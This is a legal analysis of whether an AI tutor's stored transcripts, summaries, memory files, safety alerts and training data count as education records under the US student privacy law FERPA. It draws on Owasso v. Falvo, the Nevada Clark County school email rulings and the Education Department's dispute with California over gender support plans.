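# Are AI Tutoring Conversation Logs Education Records Under Student Privacy Law?

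## What the question asks and what the law calls an education record

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a US federal law passed in 1974, governs what schools do with records about their students. It gives parents a right to see those records and limits when schools can release them without consent. Nearly all of its provisions depend on one defined term, "education record". AI tutoring programs now produce a great deal of text about individual children, including what they asked, what they got wrong and what they mentioned in passing. If that text is an education record, a parent can demand to read it, and the school generally needs consent or a statutory exception to share it.

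An AI tutoring log can be an education record. A stored log that identifies a particular student, and that somebody holds on a school's behalf, fits the wording of the legal definition. The doubt is over whether a school, or someone acting for it, has "maintained" the log, as the definition requires. The statute does not define "maintained", and courts disagree about what it means for digital messages stored on a server. No US court appears to have ruled on AI tutoring logs, so the answer has to come from the statute, cases about other kinds of record, and what regulators have done. AACRAO, the American registrars' association, sells a webinar on when chatbot interaction logs become education records, which suggests that the people who administer the law day to day do not think the matter is settled.

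### One tutoring session and the six items it leaves behind

Suppose a 12-year-old at a public middle school logs in to an AI tutor that her district has under contract. She is adding fractions. She writes that 1/2 plus 1/3 is 2/5, and the tutor asks her to draw both fractions and look again. Partway through she types that she missed last night's homework because her parents are getting divorced and she was at her father's. Twenty minutes later she logs out. The system has by then produced, or will later help to produce, six things:

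- (a) A transcript. The program sends each message to a server, which saves the text and the tutor's reply together with the time and the child's account number.
- (b) A summary on the teacher's dashboard. A language model condenses the transcript into a few lines, for instance that this student adds the numerators and denominators separately.
- (c) A memory file. The software picks out facts that may be useful next time (she likes diagrams, she has trouble with common denominators, her parents are divorcing), saves them, and feeds them to the model at the start of later sessions.
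- (d) A safety alert. A filter scans the messages for signs of distress or danger and sends a flag, with the sentence that set it off, to a counselor or administrator. A remark about divorce might not trip every filter; here it does.
- (e) Telemetry. The product logs technical facts about its own running, such as log-in times, device type and seconds spent on each problem. Some entries carry the account number and others only a random session code.
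- (f) A fine-tuned model. Months later the vendor takes many thousands of such chats and trains an existing model further on them, which changes the model's internal numbers, its weights.

Products differ in how many of these they create. The trade publication VKTR describes student-initiated tutoring tools that do not retain interaction histories. If a tool keeps nothing after the session, there is little to classify. The example assumes a product that does keep data.

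### The two halves of the definition

FERPA's text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, defines education records as "records, files, documents, and other materials" that "contain information directly related to a student" and are "maintained by an educational agency or institution" or by a person acting for one. The US Department of Education's regulations, published online in the eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations?*, repeat both conditions almost word for word. They also define "record" very broadly, as "any information recorded in any way", with examples including handwriting, computer media and microfiche.

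So the form of a chat log doesn't prevent it from being an education record. The definitions still fit chat logs awkwardly, because the Department last amended them in December 2011, eleven years before ChatGPT. The National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, points out that the rules as a whole predate the widespread use of classroom technology, and that districts have to work out for themselves how the law applies to AI (NEA, 2025).

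The regulations don't define "directly related," but courts have looked for a close connection to a particular student, more than a passing mention. The same regulations' definition of personally identifiable information is a fair guide to what counts. It covers names, student numbers and anything else "linked or linkable to a specific student" that would let a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, identify the student with reasonable certainty. The transcript, dashboard summary, memory file and alert easily meet this half of the definition of an education record because they are stored under one child's account and are about her. Telemetry also meets it if the account number is attached, but may not if the only label is a random code that nobody can trace back to a student.

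The fine-tuned model is harder to classify. Nobody can read about this girl's fractions in a file of weights, and it would be a stretch to call the weights information directly related to her. That description fits the chats used to train the model better, at least until someone removes what identifies her. Clarke (2026), writing in a law journal, says FERPA's permissions matter most at de-identification, because the data stop being education records once a vendor removes certain identifiers. Clarke thinks the standard for removal is minimal.

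An education record does not have to be academic. The National Association of College and University Attorneys (NACUA) tells its members to stop using the variant phrase "educational records" because it misleads people into thinking otherwise. *Statement of Cody Venzke* (2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists medical and disciplinary files, surveillance videos and emails about students among the things the term can include. Venzke is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union and has written a treatise on student privacy law. On that understanding, the sentence about the divorce is as much a part of the record as the wrong arithmetic answer.

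"Maintained" is harder to define. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court described records kept in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a permanent secure database, and later courts have interpreted that description differently. A record need not be on the school's premises, though, because the statute also covers records maintained by a person "acting for" the school. A company that stores transcripts for a district under contract can be such a person. If the girl's father had bought the same tutor for use at home, and she had typed the same words into it, FERPA would not apply because nobody would be holding the log for a school.

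### What the law leaves out, and whom it covers

Congress and the Department have excluded several kinds of record from the definition. Three of these exclusions come close to covering the six items, but I think none of them does.

A teacher's private notes are outside FERPA. The statute exempts records of school personnel that stay in the sole possession of the person who made them and that nobody else sees except a substitute. The regulations add that the maker must use them only as a personal memory aid. If the girl's teacher reads the dashboard and writes "common denominators, check Thursday" in a notebook, that note is exempt. The dashboard summary probably isn't, because software wrote it, a vendor stores it, and administrators can often open it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's registrar classifies AI meeting summaries as sole-possession records or education records depending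 on how people use them. Under that approach, a summary that only one teacher can see might be exempt, though the statute refers to records of "personnel", which fits poorly with text that no person wrote.

The regulations also exempt grades on papers that students mark for one another, until a teacher collects and records them. An AI tutor that marks an answer of 2/5 wrong is doing something similar, but the exemption covers only peer grading, and the tutor, unlike a classmate, saves a copy.

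FERPA also exempts the records of a school's law enforcement unit, which matters for the safety alert. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains that the unit must have created the record, created it for a law enforcement purpose, and maintained it. An alert that the tutor's filter generates and sends to a school police officer does not meet the first requirement, because the officer did not create it. A report that the officer then writes for their own investigation could meet all three. Another exemption, for medical and psychological treatment records, applies only to students who are 18 or older or in college, so it would not cover a counselor's file on a 12-year-old.

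A school's name for a file doesn't affect whether it is an education record. In its annual letter to school systems in August 2026, the Department said that parents' rights extend to "unofficial records" and cumulative files as well as official records (Deseret News, 2026). The definition may soon change. The Department has indicated that it will issue new FERPA regulations, and The Bruman Group, a law firm, expects them to define "education record" more broadly, mainly to cover records of gender identity (*The Federal Update*, 2026). Wording broad enough to do that could also cover chat logs, whether or not the Department had them in mind.

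FERPA applies to schools and school agencies that receive money under programs the Department of Education administers, including public school districts and most colleges. The National Law Review's *The Development of AI and Protecting Student Data Privacy* notes that it does not cover private schools that take no such funds. The same AI tutor could therefore produce education records at one school but not at another. FERPA's duties fall on the school and bind the vendor mostly through its contract.

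The student's parents hold the rights until she turns 18 or enrolls in a postsecondary institution, whichever comes first. The rights then pass to her. The law also covers former students, so if the district still has the fractions transcript six years from now, she will be the one entitled to ask for it.

### What follows from the label

A parent may inspect an education record, and the school must respond to the request within a reasonable time, up to 45 days. If a record concerns more than one student, each family may see only the part about its own child. If the girl had also typed a story about a classmate's suspension, the district might have to withhold those lines. The regulations define "parent" to include any natural parent or guardian, so unless a court order prevents it, both parents could ask to read what their daughter told the tutor about their divorce.

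However, the parent has to ask. Schools must tell parents each year that the rights exist, but FERPA doesn't require them to volunteer what is in a record. Venzke argues that a duty to notify families about every part of a record would overwhelm everyone. This limits what parents learn about AI tutoring, since a parent who has never heard of a memory file is unlikely to request one.

A parent may also challenge a record's contents. The statute requires an opportunity for a hearing on whether the record is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the student's privacy, with a chance to have bad data corrected or deleted and to add a written explanation. This could matter for items (b) and (c), where software has drawn conclusions. For example, the memory file might say that the parents are divorced when they have only separated, or the summary might say that the student "cannot add fractions"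 based on one distracted evening. The 1974 sponsor, Senator James Buckley, worried about erroneous material entering school files that families could not see, and a machine-written profile raises the same concern.

Finally, the school needs written consent before it releases the record or identifying information from it. The consent must specify which records will be released, why, and to whom. There are many exceptions. Schools may share records with their own staff and, on conditions, with vendors who count as "school officials", which is how most classroom software operates without individual consent. They may also disclose records in an emergency when someone needs the information to protect health or safety, which could cover passing on a serious alert of the kind in item (d). The regulations also allow the release of records once the school or vendor has removed all identifying information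 and reasonably determined that nobody could identify the student from what remains. The Congressional Research Service, citing Department guidance, gives the example of data on how long students take over a task, which is a form of telemetry.

### Enforcement, and why judges seldom reach the definition

FERPA denies federal funds to schools that have a policy of denying parents access to records, or a "policy or practice" of releasing records without consent. A teacher who mistakenly emails one transcript may therefore not trigger the penalty.

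A parent can complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office, which investigates and sends its findings to both sides. If the office traces a violation to a policy or practice, it tells the school what to fix and allows a reasonable time to do so. The Secretary of Education can act only if the school still refuses, by withholding payments, seeking a cease-and-desist order or ending the school's eligibility for funds. Ending eligibility also requires a finding that voluntary means will not work. The Justice Department can sue too, and it won an injunction to stop Miami University in Ohio from releasing student disciplinary records. If a vendor lets others see records without the required consent, schools must cut off its access to education records for at least five years.

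The ultimate sanction is so large that it has mostly worked as a threat. Education Week (2002) reported that no district or college had ever lost funding under the law, because schools generally did what the Department's privacy office told them. The Department has lately been more aggressive, though not about tutoring software. It has warned California that the state could lose $4.9 billion a year in a dispute over parents' access to records about gender identity, and in 2026 it signed an agreement with the Justice Department to get help enforcing student privacy law.

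Families cannot sue under FERPA themselves because of *Gonzaga University v. Doe*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2002. Doe was a student who needed an affidavit from the university to become a certified teacher. A university employee looked into allegations against him, discussed them with the state certification agency, identifying him by name, and then told him he would not get the affidavit. He sued under FERPA and state law, and a jury awarded him more than $1.15 million, UPI (2002) reported. The Supreme Court had to decide whether he could enforce FERPA through Section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets people sue over violations of their federal rights.

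Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that individuals could not sue to enforce FERPA. If Congress wants to create new rights that individuals can enforce this way, it must do so in "clear and unambiguous terms", and FERPA's instructions about funding did not meet that standard. Justices Breyer and Souter disagreed with part of the reasoning but agreed that Congress had not intended private suits. Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Justice Ginsburg. Education Week's report on the ruling (2002) gives their main objection, which was that FERPA does create individual rights, such as a parent's right to inspect a child's records. The wording gives the dissent some support, since the statute does use the word "right", but the word appears in a sentence about who may receive federal funds, and seven justices thought that context decisive.

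The decision also means that courts rarely have to say what an education record is, because parents cannot sue under FERPA. The question comes up in evidence disputes in other lawsuits, in occasional suits by the Justice Department, and in special education cases, where the regulations borrow FERPA's definition. A bill in the 119th Congress, the Parental Rights Relief Act, would let families sue, though they would still have to show a concrete injury to get into federal court. Until something like it passes, a direct ruling on an AI tutor's logs is more likely to come from a special education dispute than from a privacy complaint.

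Other laws may still protect data that FERPA doesn't cover. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers "personal information" that online services collect from children under 13, so what matters is the girl's age rather than the meaning of "maintained". State student privacy laws often use terms such as "covered information" or "student data", which can include material a vendor gathers through a school product even if it is not an education record. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects "personal data", which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

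## When a stored message is maintained, in the Nevada school email case

A footnote in a case about email appears to be the closest any US court has come to ruling on an AI tutor's logs. In *Clark Cnty. School Dist. v. Dist. Ct. (Angalia B.)* (2025), the Nevada Supreme Court held that an email about a student does not become an education record just because the school district stores it. The court added in the footnote that AI services' inputs and outputs would usually fall outside the definition too. The case did not involve an AI product, so the footnote isn't binding. The email ruling itself depended largely on the meaning of "maintained", which a panel of the same court had interpreted the opposite way eight months earlier.

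### A request for every email that named one student

J.B. attends a school for special-needs children in the Clark County School District. His grandmother and adoptive mother, Angalia B., makes his educational decisions under a court order. She asked the district for his education records, thought the set she received was incomplete, and then asked for every email in the district's Google system that identified him by name or initials. A school official replied that the school did not store education records with Google. The district later argued that an email becomes an education record only when somebody prints it and puts it in the student's file.

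She wanted the emails partly for a special education complaint alleging that the district was trying to move J.B. to an unsuitable school and that his individualized education plan was inadequate. The parties later settled that complaint. FERPA gives families no right to sue, but a Nevada statute requires public schools to comply with FERPA when a parent or guardian asks for records. J.B. already had a child welfare case open in a Nevada court. The judge in that case added the district as a party and, in May 2024, ordered it to hand over every email that referred to J.B. The district asked the Nevada Supreme Court to throw out the order.

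### What the Supreme Court decided in Owasso

Both sides relied on *Owasso Independent School District No. I-011 v. Falvo* (2002), the only case in which the U.S. Supreme Court has interpreted "maintained". Kristja Falvo had three children at school in a suburb of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Their teachers had students mark each other's papers while the teacher explained the answers, and sometimes call out the scores. Falvo said this embarrassed her children, and she sued, arguing that a marked paper was an education record and that letting a classmate see the grade was an unlawful release. A federal appeals court agreed with her.

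The Supreme Court reversed, with no justice dissenting. Justice Anthony Kennedy cited a dictionary that defined "maintain" as to keep in existence, preserve or retain. He wrote that students who hold a classmate's paper for a few minutes don't maintain it, and that they aren't acting for the school when they mark it. He said the word suggests records kept in a filing cabinet or on a "permanent secure database", perhaps even after the student has left.

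Kennedy also inferred from other parts of FERPA that a school keeps its education records with "a single central custodian", such as its registrar. The statute requires a school to keep a record of who has asked to see a student's file, and it mentions an official and assistants who have custody of the file. It also entitles parents to a hearing on whether a record is accurate, and he doubted that Congress had wanted to provide one for every spelling test.

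The holding was much narrower than the reasoning. The Court held only that FERPA does not cover grades on peer-marked papers, at least until the teacher collects them and writes them in a grade book. It did not decide whether the grade book is an education record, or whether the law protects grades on assignments students have handed in. It also did not adopt the general rule that the federal government had urged in support of the school. Under that rule, education records would include final grades, test scores, attendance, counseling and disciplinary records, but not homework or classroom work.

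Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but objected to the idea of a central custodian and called the majority's approach "incurably confusing". Congress had exempted notes that stay in a teacher's sole possession. He argued that if only a registrar's files counted, those notes would never have been covered and the exemption would have no purpose.

Lawyers and judges still disagree about how much of Kennedy's opinion they have to follow. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Are Student Emails "Maintained" under FERPA?* (2026), calls the passages about the custodian and the database dicta, meaning remarks that the court did not need to make and that later courts may ignore. That seems a little too strong for the database sentence, because Kennedy used it to explain why student graders don't maintain papers. The label is fairer for the custodian sentence, because Kennedy wrote only that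 the statute "implies" a custodian and then limited the decision to peer grading. In any case, the database sentence mentions a secure database alongside a filing cabinet, but it doesn't settle how a court should treat a database that saves everything.

### How the Nevada court changed its mind

A panel of three Nevada justices ruled first, on March 6, 2025, in *Clark County School District v. The Eighth Judicial District Court* (2025). Justice Lee wrote that when the Supreme Court decided *Owasso*, someone who wanted to keep an email might have had to save it to a file or even print it. Google Vault, the tool named in Angalia's request, could store every email immediately and permanently. The panel found nothing in FERPA or *Owasso* that required a sign that the school meant to set a record apart, though some courts had looked for one. In its view, a school maintains a record once it is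 in the school's secure database or storage system. The panel said it read "maintained" broadly so that new kinds of storage would not undermine the decision.

Angalia still did not get the emails. Nobody had read them, so the panel told the trial judge to review them privately and decide which were "directly related" to J.B. and which only mentioned him. The district had complained about the cost of collecting the emails but acknowledged that an IT specialist could run the search.

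The district then asked the full court to reconsider, with support from the Washoe County school district. Thompson Coburn reports that Clark County said in its petition that the ruling had already led to burdensome new requests for email. The Nevada Supreme Court withdrew the panel's opinion on June 23, 2025.

On November 26 the full court ruled four to three for the district, with all three members of the original panel dissenting. Justice Stiglich, writing for the majority, accepted that an email can be an education record, but only if the district or its agent takes "affirmative and intentional steps" to treat it as an institutional record and stores it with a designated person in a designated place. The district ultimately decides which materials qualify.

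Much of the majority's reasoning was practical. A preliminary search for J.B.'s initials, or for one initial with a first or last name, had returned millions of results, though that number probably reflects the breadth of the search more than how often anyone wrote about J.B. If each of those emails were an education record, the district would have to log access to it and let the family challenge its contents, and the majority could not believe that legislators had wanted this for casual messages. The majority also cited the district's own regulation, which lists such things as test results, attendance and discipline files, and grade books. It said the list was not decisive, but thought an email to a student about a particular assignment was nothing like those items.

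Lee's dissent relied on a statement from the congressional debates that parents should have access to everything in the institutional records that a school keeps on each student in the normal course of business and uses in "decisions that affect the life of the student". She also argued that cloud systems had made the majority's test obsolete, because software can tie a message to a student without anyone filing it. The district had chosen a system that it knew would store emails automatically and let staff search them, so in her view the intention was "built into the system itself". She warned that a school could abuse the majority's rule by never filing an email it wanted to withhold from a parent.

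The majority's opinion addresses AI in a footnote. The justices worried that a broad definition would force districts to open up workplace chat applications such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, and they thought the inputs and outputs of large language models would be even harder to deal with. They wrote that such text might be on a central server but "would lack the hallmark of being intentionally maintained as to a specific student" unless the district designated it as an education record.

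Read literally, the footnote covers the girl's fractions session. But the justices were writing about every AI service a district might license, including a chatbot a principal uses to draft a newsletter. Their description is accurate for most of these services but doubtful for a tutor that gives each child an account and saves the child's work there. A school district's lawyer will certainly quote the footnote, but a court outside Nevada could set it aside fairly easily, both for that reason and because the Nevada court was interpreting a federal definition that its legislature had borrowed.

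### Where other courts stand

Benjamin Daniels and Joseph Gasser, two lawyers who surveyed the cases in *"Fleeting" or "Permanent"* (2018), found that most courts, like the one in Nevada, held that schools do not maintain emails, while a sizable minority held that they do.

Courts most often cite *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009), a ruling from a federal district court in California. The family of a special education student asked for every email about him in electronic form. The county office had purged the electronic copies and sent printouts from his file. Judge Lawrence O'Neill compared emails to the papers in *Owasso* because of their "fleeting nature" and held that the office maintained only the ones it had printed and filed. He also noted that the student had offered no evidence that the office kept any records electronically, so the case is a weaker guide for a district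 that keeps everything on servers.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled similarly in *E.D. v. Colonial School District* (2017). The Student Press Law Center's *Pennsylvania court ruling strengthens journalists' claim of access to emails* (2017) quotes him calling the messages "casual discussions". He said the result could have been different if the district had kept copies "as part of its record filing system with the intention of maintaining them". State education officials have applied the same idea to special education disputes. Under a hearing decision published by the Delaware Department of Education (2024), an email is an education record only if the district maintains it in the student's file. Connecticut's special education bureau reached a similar conclusion about emails that staff had used to communicate but had not filed, according to Pullman & Comley's *Student E-Mails, FERPA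 and FOIA*.

Two federal appeals courts have also sided with schools, though neither decision is binding precedent. In *Burnett v. San Mateo Foster City School District* (2018), the Ninth Circuit approved a district's decision to hand over only the emails it had printed and added to a student's physical file. The court said the district had not maintained the other emails in a physical folder or a secure electronic database. A tutoring company's server could well be such a database. In *Doe v. Rutgers* (2023), a former graduate student objected to a $4,995 fee for 4,608 pages of faculty and staff emails, because schools may not charge students for retrieving their education records. The Third Circuit quoted the custodian sentence from *Owasso* as the rule. It held that the emails were not his institutional records and that no central custodian held them, so the university could charge.

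The leading case for the minority is *State ex rel. ESPN v. Ohio State Univ.* (2012). ESPN had asked for emails about football players who traded team memorabilia for tattoos. The Supreme Court of Ohio held that the university maintained them. Its athletics department kept a copy of every email its staff sent or received, nobody could delete the copies, and the department organized its scanned documents by student-athlete. The court said these records were unlike the papers that passed through students' hands in *Owasso*.

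A Michigan court disagreed with a university that made much the same argument. In *MacKinac Center for Public Policy v. Michigan State University* (2023), a policy group requested emails about Stephen Hsu, an administrator whom some students wanted removed. The university released many of them but blacked out students' names and contact details, citing FERPA. The Michigan Court of Appeals said that possessing the emails was not the same as maintaining them. A university always possesses what it is trying to withhold, so the word "maintained" would add nothing if possession were enough. The court wanted evidence that the university had purposely preserved the information, or had kept it in a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database "specifically related to the students".

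Ohio State and Michigan State argued that emails were education records so that they could withhold them from outsiders, while Clark County argued that they were not so that it could withhold them from a guardian. If a district persuades a court that an AI transcript is not an education record, the girl's father loses his FERPA right to read it, but the transcript also loses FERPA's protection against release to anyone else. A journalist or a neighbor could ask for it under a public records law, and the district would need some other reason to refuse. The Nevada majority wrote at length about the burden of giving families access but did not discuss this consequence.

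The Education Department's planned FERPA regulations could settle the matter, but they may not address it. Thompson Coburn notes that the Biden administration planned rules partly to deal with digital records but never issued them, and that the current administration's published summary of its plan does not mention digital records.

### Whether the messages are about the student

A message can be about something other than the student who wrote it. Thompson Coburn describes two cases that courts often use to decide whether a record is directly related to a student. In *Rhea v. District Board of Trustees of Santa Fe College* (2013), a Florida court held that an emailed complaint about a professor was directly related to the student who sent it. The email identified the student, showed that the student was enrolled in the class, and gave the student's impressions of it. In *BRV, Inc. v. Superior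 Court* (2006), a California court held that a report on an investigation of a school administrator was not directly related to the students it named. The Michigan court likewise thought that the students' emails were about Hsu and only tangentially related to the students.

On that reasoning, a student's question to an AI tutor about the causes of the Civil War might be mainly about the Civil War. But in a tutoring session, even a plain factual question gives the teacher some evidence of what the student does not yet know, and the software saves it for that student along with her wrong answers. The fractions transcript also contains the student's remark about her parents, so it is hard to see it as being about anything other than her.

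A safety alert is even more closely connected to the student. The withdrawn Nevada opinion and the later dissent both cited a Pennsylvania decision that treats records of a student's discipline, or of harm to the student, as directly related to that student.

### The storage test and the intent test applied to one session

Whether the tutoring company's servers count as the school's storage depends on the company's contract with the school. If they do, the transcript is an education record under the March panel's test because the system has saved it in a secure database under the girl's account. The dashboard summary is also an education record if the system saves it. If the software writes a new summary each time the teacher opens the page and then discards it, there is nothing for a parent to inspect. The safety alert is an education record in the company's system, and the emailed copy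 in the counselor's inbox is another.

The storage test covers too much. A student who uses the tutor three times a week would have more than a hundred transcripts by the end of the school year. Her parents could inspect every one and demand a hearing on whether the tutor had marked an answer correctly. Kennedy thought that result was absurd for spelling tests, and it would be no more sensible for tutoring transcripts.

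The November test gives different results for the three items. Under the footnote, the transcript probably isn't an education record in Nevada unless the district has designated it as one. The dashboard summary's status depends on what the school does with it. If the teacher looks at it and forgets it, nobody has treated it as an institutional record. If the school files the summaries with the girl's test results and uses them to place her in a math group, they start to resemble the class record books on Clark County's list.

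The alert is the most likely of the three to qualify. The product sends it to a particular counselor or administrator. If that person opens a case file and records the call they made to the girl's mother, a designated person is keeping the alert in a designated place. The government's brief in *Owasso* also listed counseling records among those that schools maintain. But if the counselor decides that a remark about divorce is harmless and deletes the message, the alert resembles the fleeting emails in *Tulare*. Parents would then be able to see and challenge the record of a serious alert, but there might be no record of a false alarm, even though several people at the school had read it.

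### How far a tutoring log resembles an email

All of these cases concern email or other messages that people sent one another. A parent's lawyer would argue that a tutoring log is different because the software files it under the student's account and keeps it by design, and because teachers use it to judge what the student has learned.

The most important difference is how the records are filed. Emails are scattered across senders' and recipients' mailboxes, so finding the ones about J.B. meant searching the whole district for his initials. Daniels and Gasser describe an Arizona case in which newspapers wanted staff emails at Pima Community College about Jared Loughner, a student there who later carried out a mass shooting. The college had to search its entire system for a word or a name, and the judge took this as a sign that it had not kept the emails in a central place. By contrast,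 an administrator can find all of the girl's transcripts by opening her account. This arrangement resembles the Ohio files organized by athlete and the database that the Michigan court said it would want to see. It also weakens the Nevada footnote, because the majority's stated reason was that AI text is not kept "as to a specific student". The software can also record who has opened an account, which reduces the worry about access logs.

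The product's built-in log storage helps the parent less. Judges called emails fleeting because recipients can delete them in moments, but a tutoring program may not let students or teachers delete anything. In Ohio, the fact that nobody could delete the emails counted in favor of calling them records. However, Clark County's email system also saved messages automatically, and that did not persuade the majority. The logs may also not be kept long enough. Kennedy imagined records that might outlast a student's enrollment, and a company that erases chats every summer is not keeping that kind of record.

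Using the log to judge learning fits the statement Lee cited from the congressional debates, but it supports protecting some items more than others. Homework also shows what a student has learned, and the *Owasso* majority was plainly reluctant to bring daily classwork under federal law. A log of twenty minutes on fractions is more like a worksheet than a report card. The dashboard summary is a better candidate for protection because a teacher might rely on it in place of marking. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Education Department and a few lower courts treat grades in a grade book as protected, a question *Owasso* left open.

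The district's lawyer can fairly reply that nobody at the school looked at the girl's session and decided to keep it. The district bought a program to teach fractions, and the program saves chats because the company built it that way. Lee argued that choosing such a system is itself the decision to keep what it saves, but that argument lost by one vote, so a parent in Nevada would need something more.

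Whether a log is maintained may depend on why the district keeps it. Schools create many records that are clearly education records without making a decision about each entry. If a student fails to scan her card in the morning, an attendance program can mark her absent with no human involved, and Clark County's own regulation lists attendance files as education records. The district made the decision earlier, when it set up a system to keep information about each student. An email archive is different because people set up email to communicate, and the information about particular students is there by accident. So if a district chose an AI tutor because teachers could follow each child's work through the year, and set the retention period accordingly, it seems fair to say that it took an intentional step to maintain the logs for all its students. That is much harder to say if the district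 never looked at the retention setting.

No court appears to have adopted this reading for tutoring software, and the Nevada majority's demand for a designated person could still defeat it. Daniels and Gasser suggest that the modern custodian is the IT administrator who decides what the servers keep, which would supply such a person. Most of the facts they say lawyers should ask about in email disputes also matter for tutoring logs, including how long the system keeps messages, whether it deletes them when a student graduates, and whether staff can search by a student's name. It would also help to see what the district wrote when it bought the tutor and what it told teachers to do with the dashboard.

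A more basic problem with the Nevada rule is that the district decides what counts as an institutional record, so it could adopt a policy that no AI chat is ever one. The Education Department does not accept that schools can exempt files from FERPA by leaving them out of the official record. A district that relied on such a policy might win in a Nevada court but still lose a complaint before the Department.

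### Chats that disappear and copies that teachers keep

If the tutor erases everything when the girl logs out, no transcript remains to consider under either test. The company's computers held her words only briefly, much as the student graders in *Owasso* held papers for a few minutes. But erasing can be incomplete. Daniels and Gasser quote a federal court's explanation that deleting a file often just marks its disk space as free, so the data can survive until something overwrites it, and copies may also remain on backup tapes. A court that followed the March panel might have to decide whether a leftover backup counts as storage. It would be odd to say that a school maintains data that no teacher or administrator knows exists.

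Some products might keep chats for a few weeks. Under the storage test, those chats would be education records until they were deleted, and a parent who requested them afterward would get nothing.

For a student in special education, the deletion could break the law. Federal rules require a school to tell parents when it no longer needs identifying information about their child to provide services. The family in *Tulare* argued that the county office broke this rule when it purged the emails, but lost because the judge held that the office had never maintained them. If a court found that a district maintained its tutoring logs, an automatic purge without notice would be harder to defend.

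Teachers can also turn a log into an education record by what they do with it. If the girl's teacher prints the fractions transcript and puts it in her permanent file, it qualifies under every ruling described here, including *Tulare*. It is less clear whether a copy saved to the teacher's own laptop qualifies. Daniels and Gasser think it relevant that somebody chose to save a message, but the Nevada majority did not mean a laptop when it referred to a designated place. The exemption for a teacher's private notes probably wouldn't apply, because the teacher did not write the transcript and the company still has the original. If the teacher grades the session and enters the mark, the mark is probably an education record. The Court did not decide in *Owasso* whether the graded chat becomes one too.

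Relying on what teachers choose to save can also make a student's file misleading. Suppose the teacher saves the session in which the girl added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5, perhaps to support a referral for extra help, but not the next week's session, in which she got every problem right. Under the intent test, only the first session is an education record. Her parents could ask the school to add a note of explanation, but FERPA would not entitle them to the transcript showing that she had learned to add fractions.

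## Parents' access to files kept outside the main record, in the gender support plan disputes

Under the Nevada court's rule, a school district largely decides which of its files are education records. Since March 2025, the U.S. Department of Education has been in disputes with states and districts over one kind of file, the gender support plan, which sets out how school staff will treat a transgender student, including which name, pronouns and restroom the student will use. Some schools have kept these plans apart from the cumulative file, the main record that follows a student through school, and some students have asked staff not to tell their parents.

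Like the gender support plans in these disputes, an AI tutor's chat logs are usually kept outside the cumulative file, and they can contain things a child wouldn't say at home. The disputes therefore bear on whether FERPA stops applying to a record because of where a school keeps it, and on whether parents may read what their child has confided. The Department and California, its main opponent, now largely agree about support plans that a parent asks to see, but they disagree about what schools and states must do before a parent asks.

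### The Department's case against California

On March 28, 2025, the U.S. Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office sent state school chiefs a letter about parents' rights. When the Department announced the letter, it complained that schools often create "Gender Plans" and then claim these are not education records. The office asked every state to document its compliance by April 30. The Department also opened investigations of California and Maine.

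The California investigation concerned AB 1955, a state law that took effect in January 2025. The law bars schools from requiring employees to disclose a student's gender identity without the student's consent, unless state or federal law requires disclosure. An advocacy group, the California Justice Center, had told the Department that the law let students keep records from their parents. State officials replied that the law only stops districts from requiring staff to disclose the information unprompted, and that parents can still inspect records on request.

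In June 2025 the Department asked California to tell its districts that support plans are "typically education records". The state answered that its earlier letters to districts were enough. On January 28, 2026, the Department found that California had violated FERPA. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the findings, in which the Department accused the state of pressuring districts to keep support plans as "unofficial records" that parents might not see even if they asked. The Department demanded six corrective actions, including certifications from districts and Department-approved teacher training, and threatened the state's federal education money.

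California sued on February 11, 2026, the last day it had to respond. It mainly argues that the Department had not identified any parent whose request a California district refused. The same day, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred the Department from withholding funds. The parties then agreed to pause the case's deadlines, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Education* showed no ruling on the merits as of mid-November.

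On the day the state sued, the California Department of Education's *Further Update Regarding FERPA* (2026) told every superintendent that parents may inspect a support plan on request, whether officials keep it "in a central file or in a separate location". Schools may store a plan separately to keep it private from other staff, students and volunteers, but that doesn't limit the parents' rights. The letter added that no California privacy or antidiscrimination law overrides those rights. Although this was close to what the federal Department had asked for in June, it wanted more by the time the letter went out.

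### Separate files and the Nevada intent test

If the mother asks for the girl's education records, a district that follows either government's position can't hand over the cumulative file and leave out the transcript just because it is in the tutoring program or because the district calls it unofficial. The same applies to the memory file, which teachers may never open. But the district could still argue that a chat log is not an education record, wherever it is kept, because nobody at the school has "maintained" it.

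The Education Department has been careless about the word "maintained". Its March 2025 announcement said that, with certain statutory exceptions, all information "directly related to a student" is part of the student's education records. This omits the other half of the definition, which requires that the records be maintained. Read literally, the announcement would cover every chat about an identifiable student, including one that the software had already erased. The Department probably didn't mean that. Its 2026 demands to California refer to documents that a school maintains "whether in official or unofficial files", and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) against a Kansas school district quotes the whole definition. Neither explains what a school has to do to maintain a record.

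The Nevada court did explain it, but a district there might read the court's requirement of intentional, designated filing as permission to leave support plans undesignated. The Department would surely object to that.

For most support plans, though, the two approaches should give the same answer. Under the Kansas district's guideline, staff hold a planning meeting, put the plan in writing and send a copy to a named senior official. They follow up within 30 days and meet again every year, and the district must keep a copy. These steps are deliberate and concern one student, so such a plan would pass the Nevada test unless the court gave the district's own label more weight than its staff's actions.

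A tutoring program saves the girl's session whether or not anyone at the school wants a record of it. The Department could therefore be right about support plans and the Nevada court right about automatically saved messages. The safety alert is closer to a support plan. If a counselor reads it and writes up how the school will help the girl through the divorce, that document is effectively a support plan.

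California and the Department's allies might well disagree about the fractions transcript. The California Justice Center argued, in a letter the Department quoted when it opened the investigation, that schools must produce a child's schoolwork when a parent makes a FERPA request. California asserts in its complaint, citing *Owasso*, that education records do not include individual classroom or homework assignments. That overstates *Owasso*, in which the Supreme Court declined to adopt such a general rule. Still, a state that tells districts to give parents access to separately kept files could also tell them that a twenty-minute tutoring session on fractions is classwork and falls outside FERPA.

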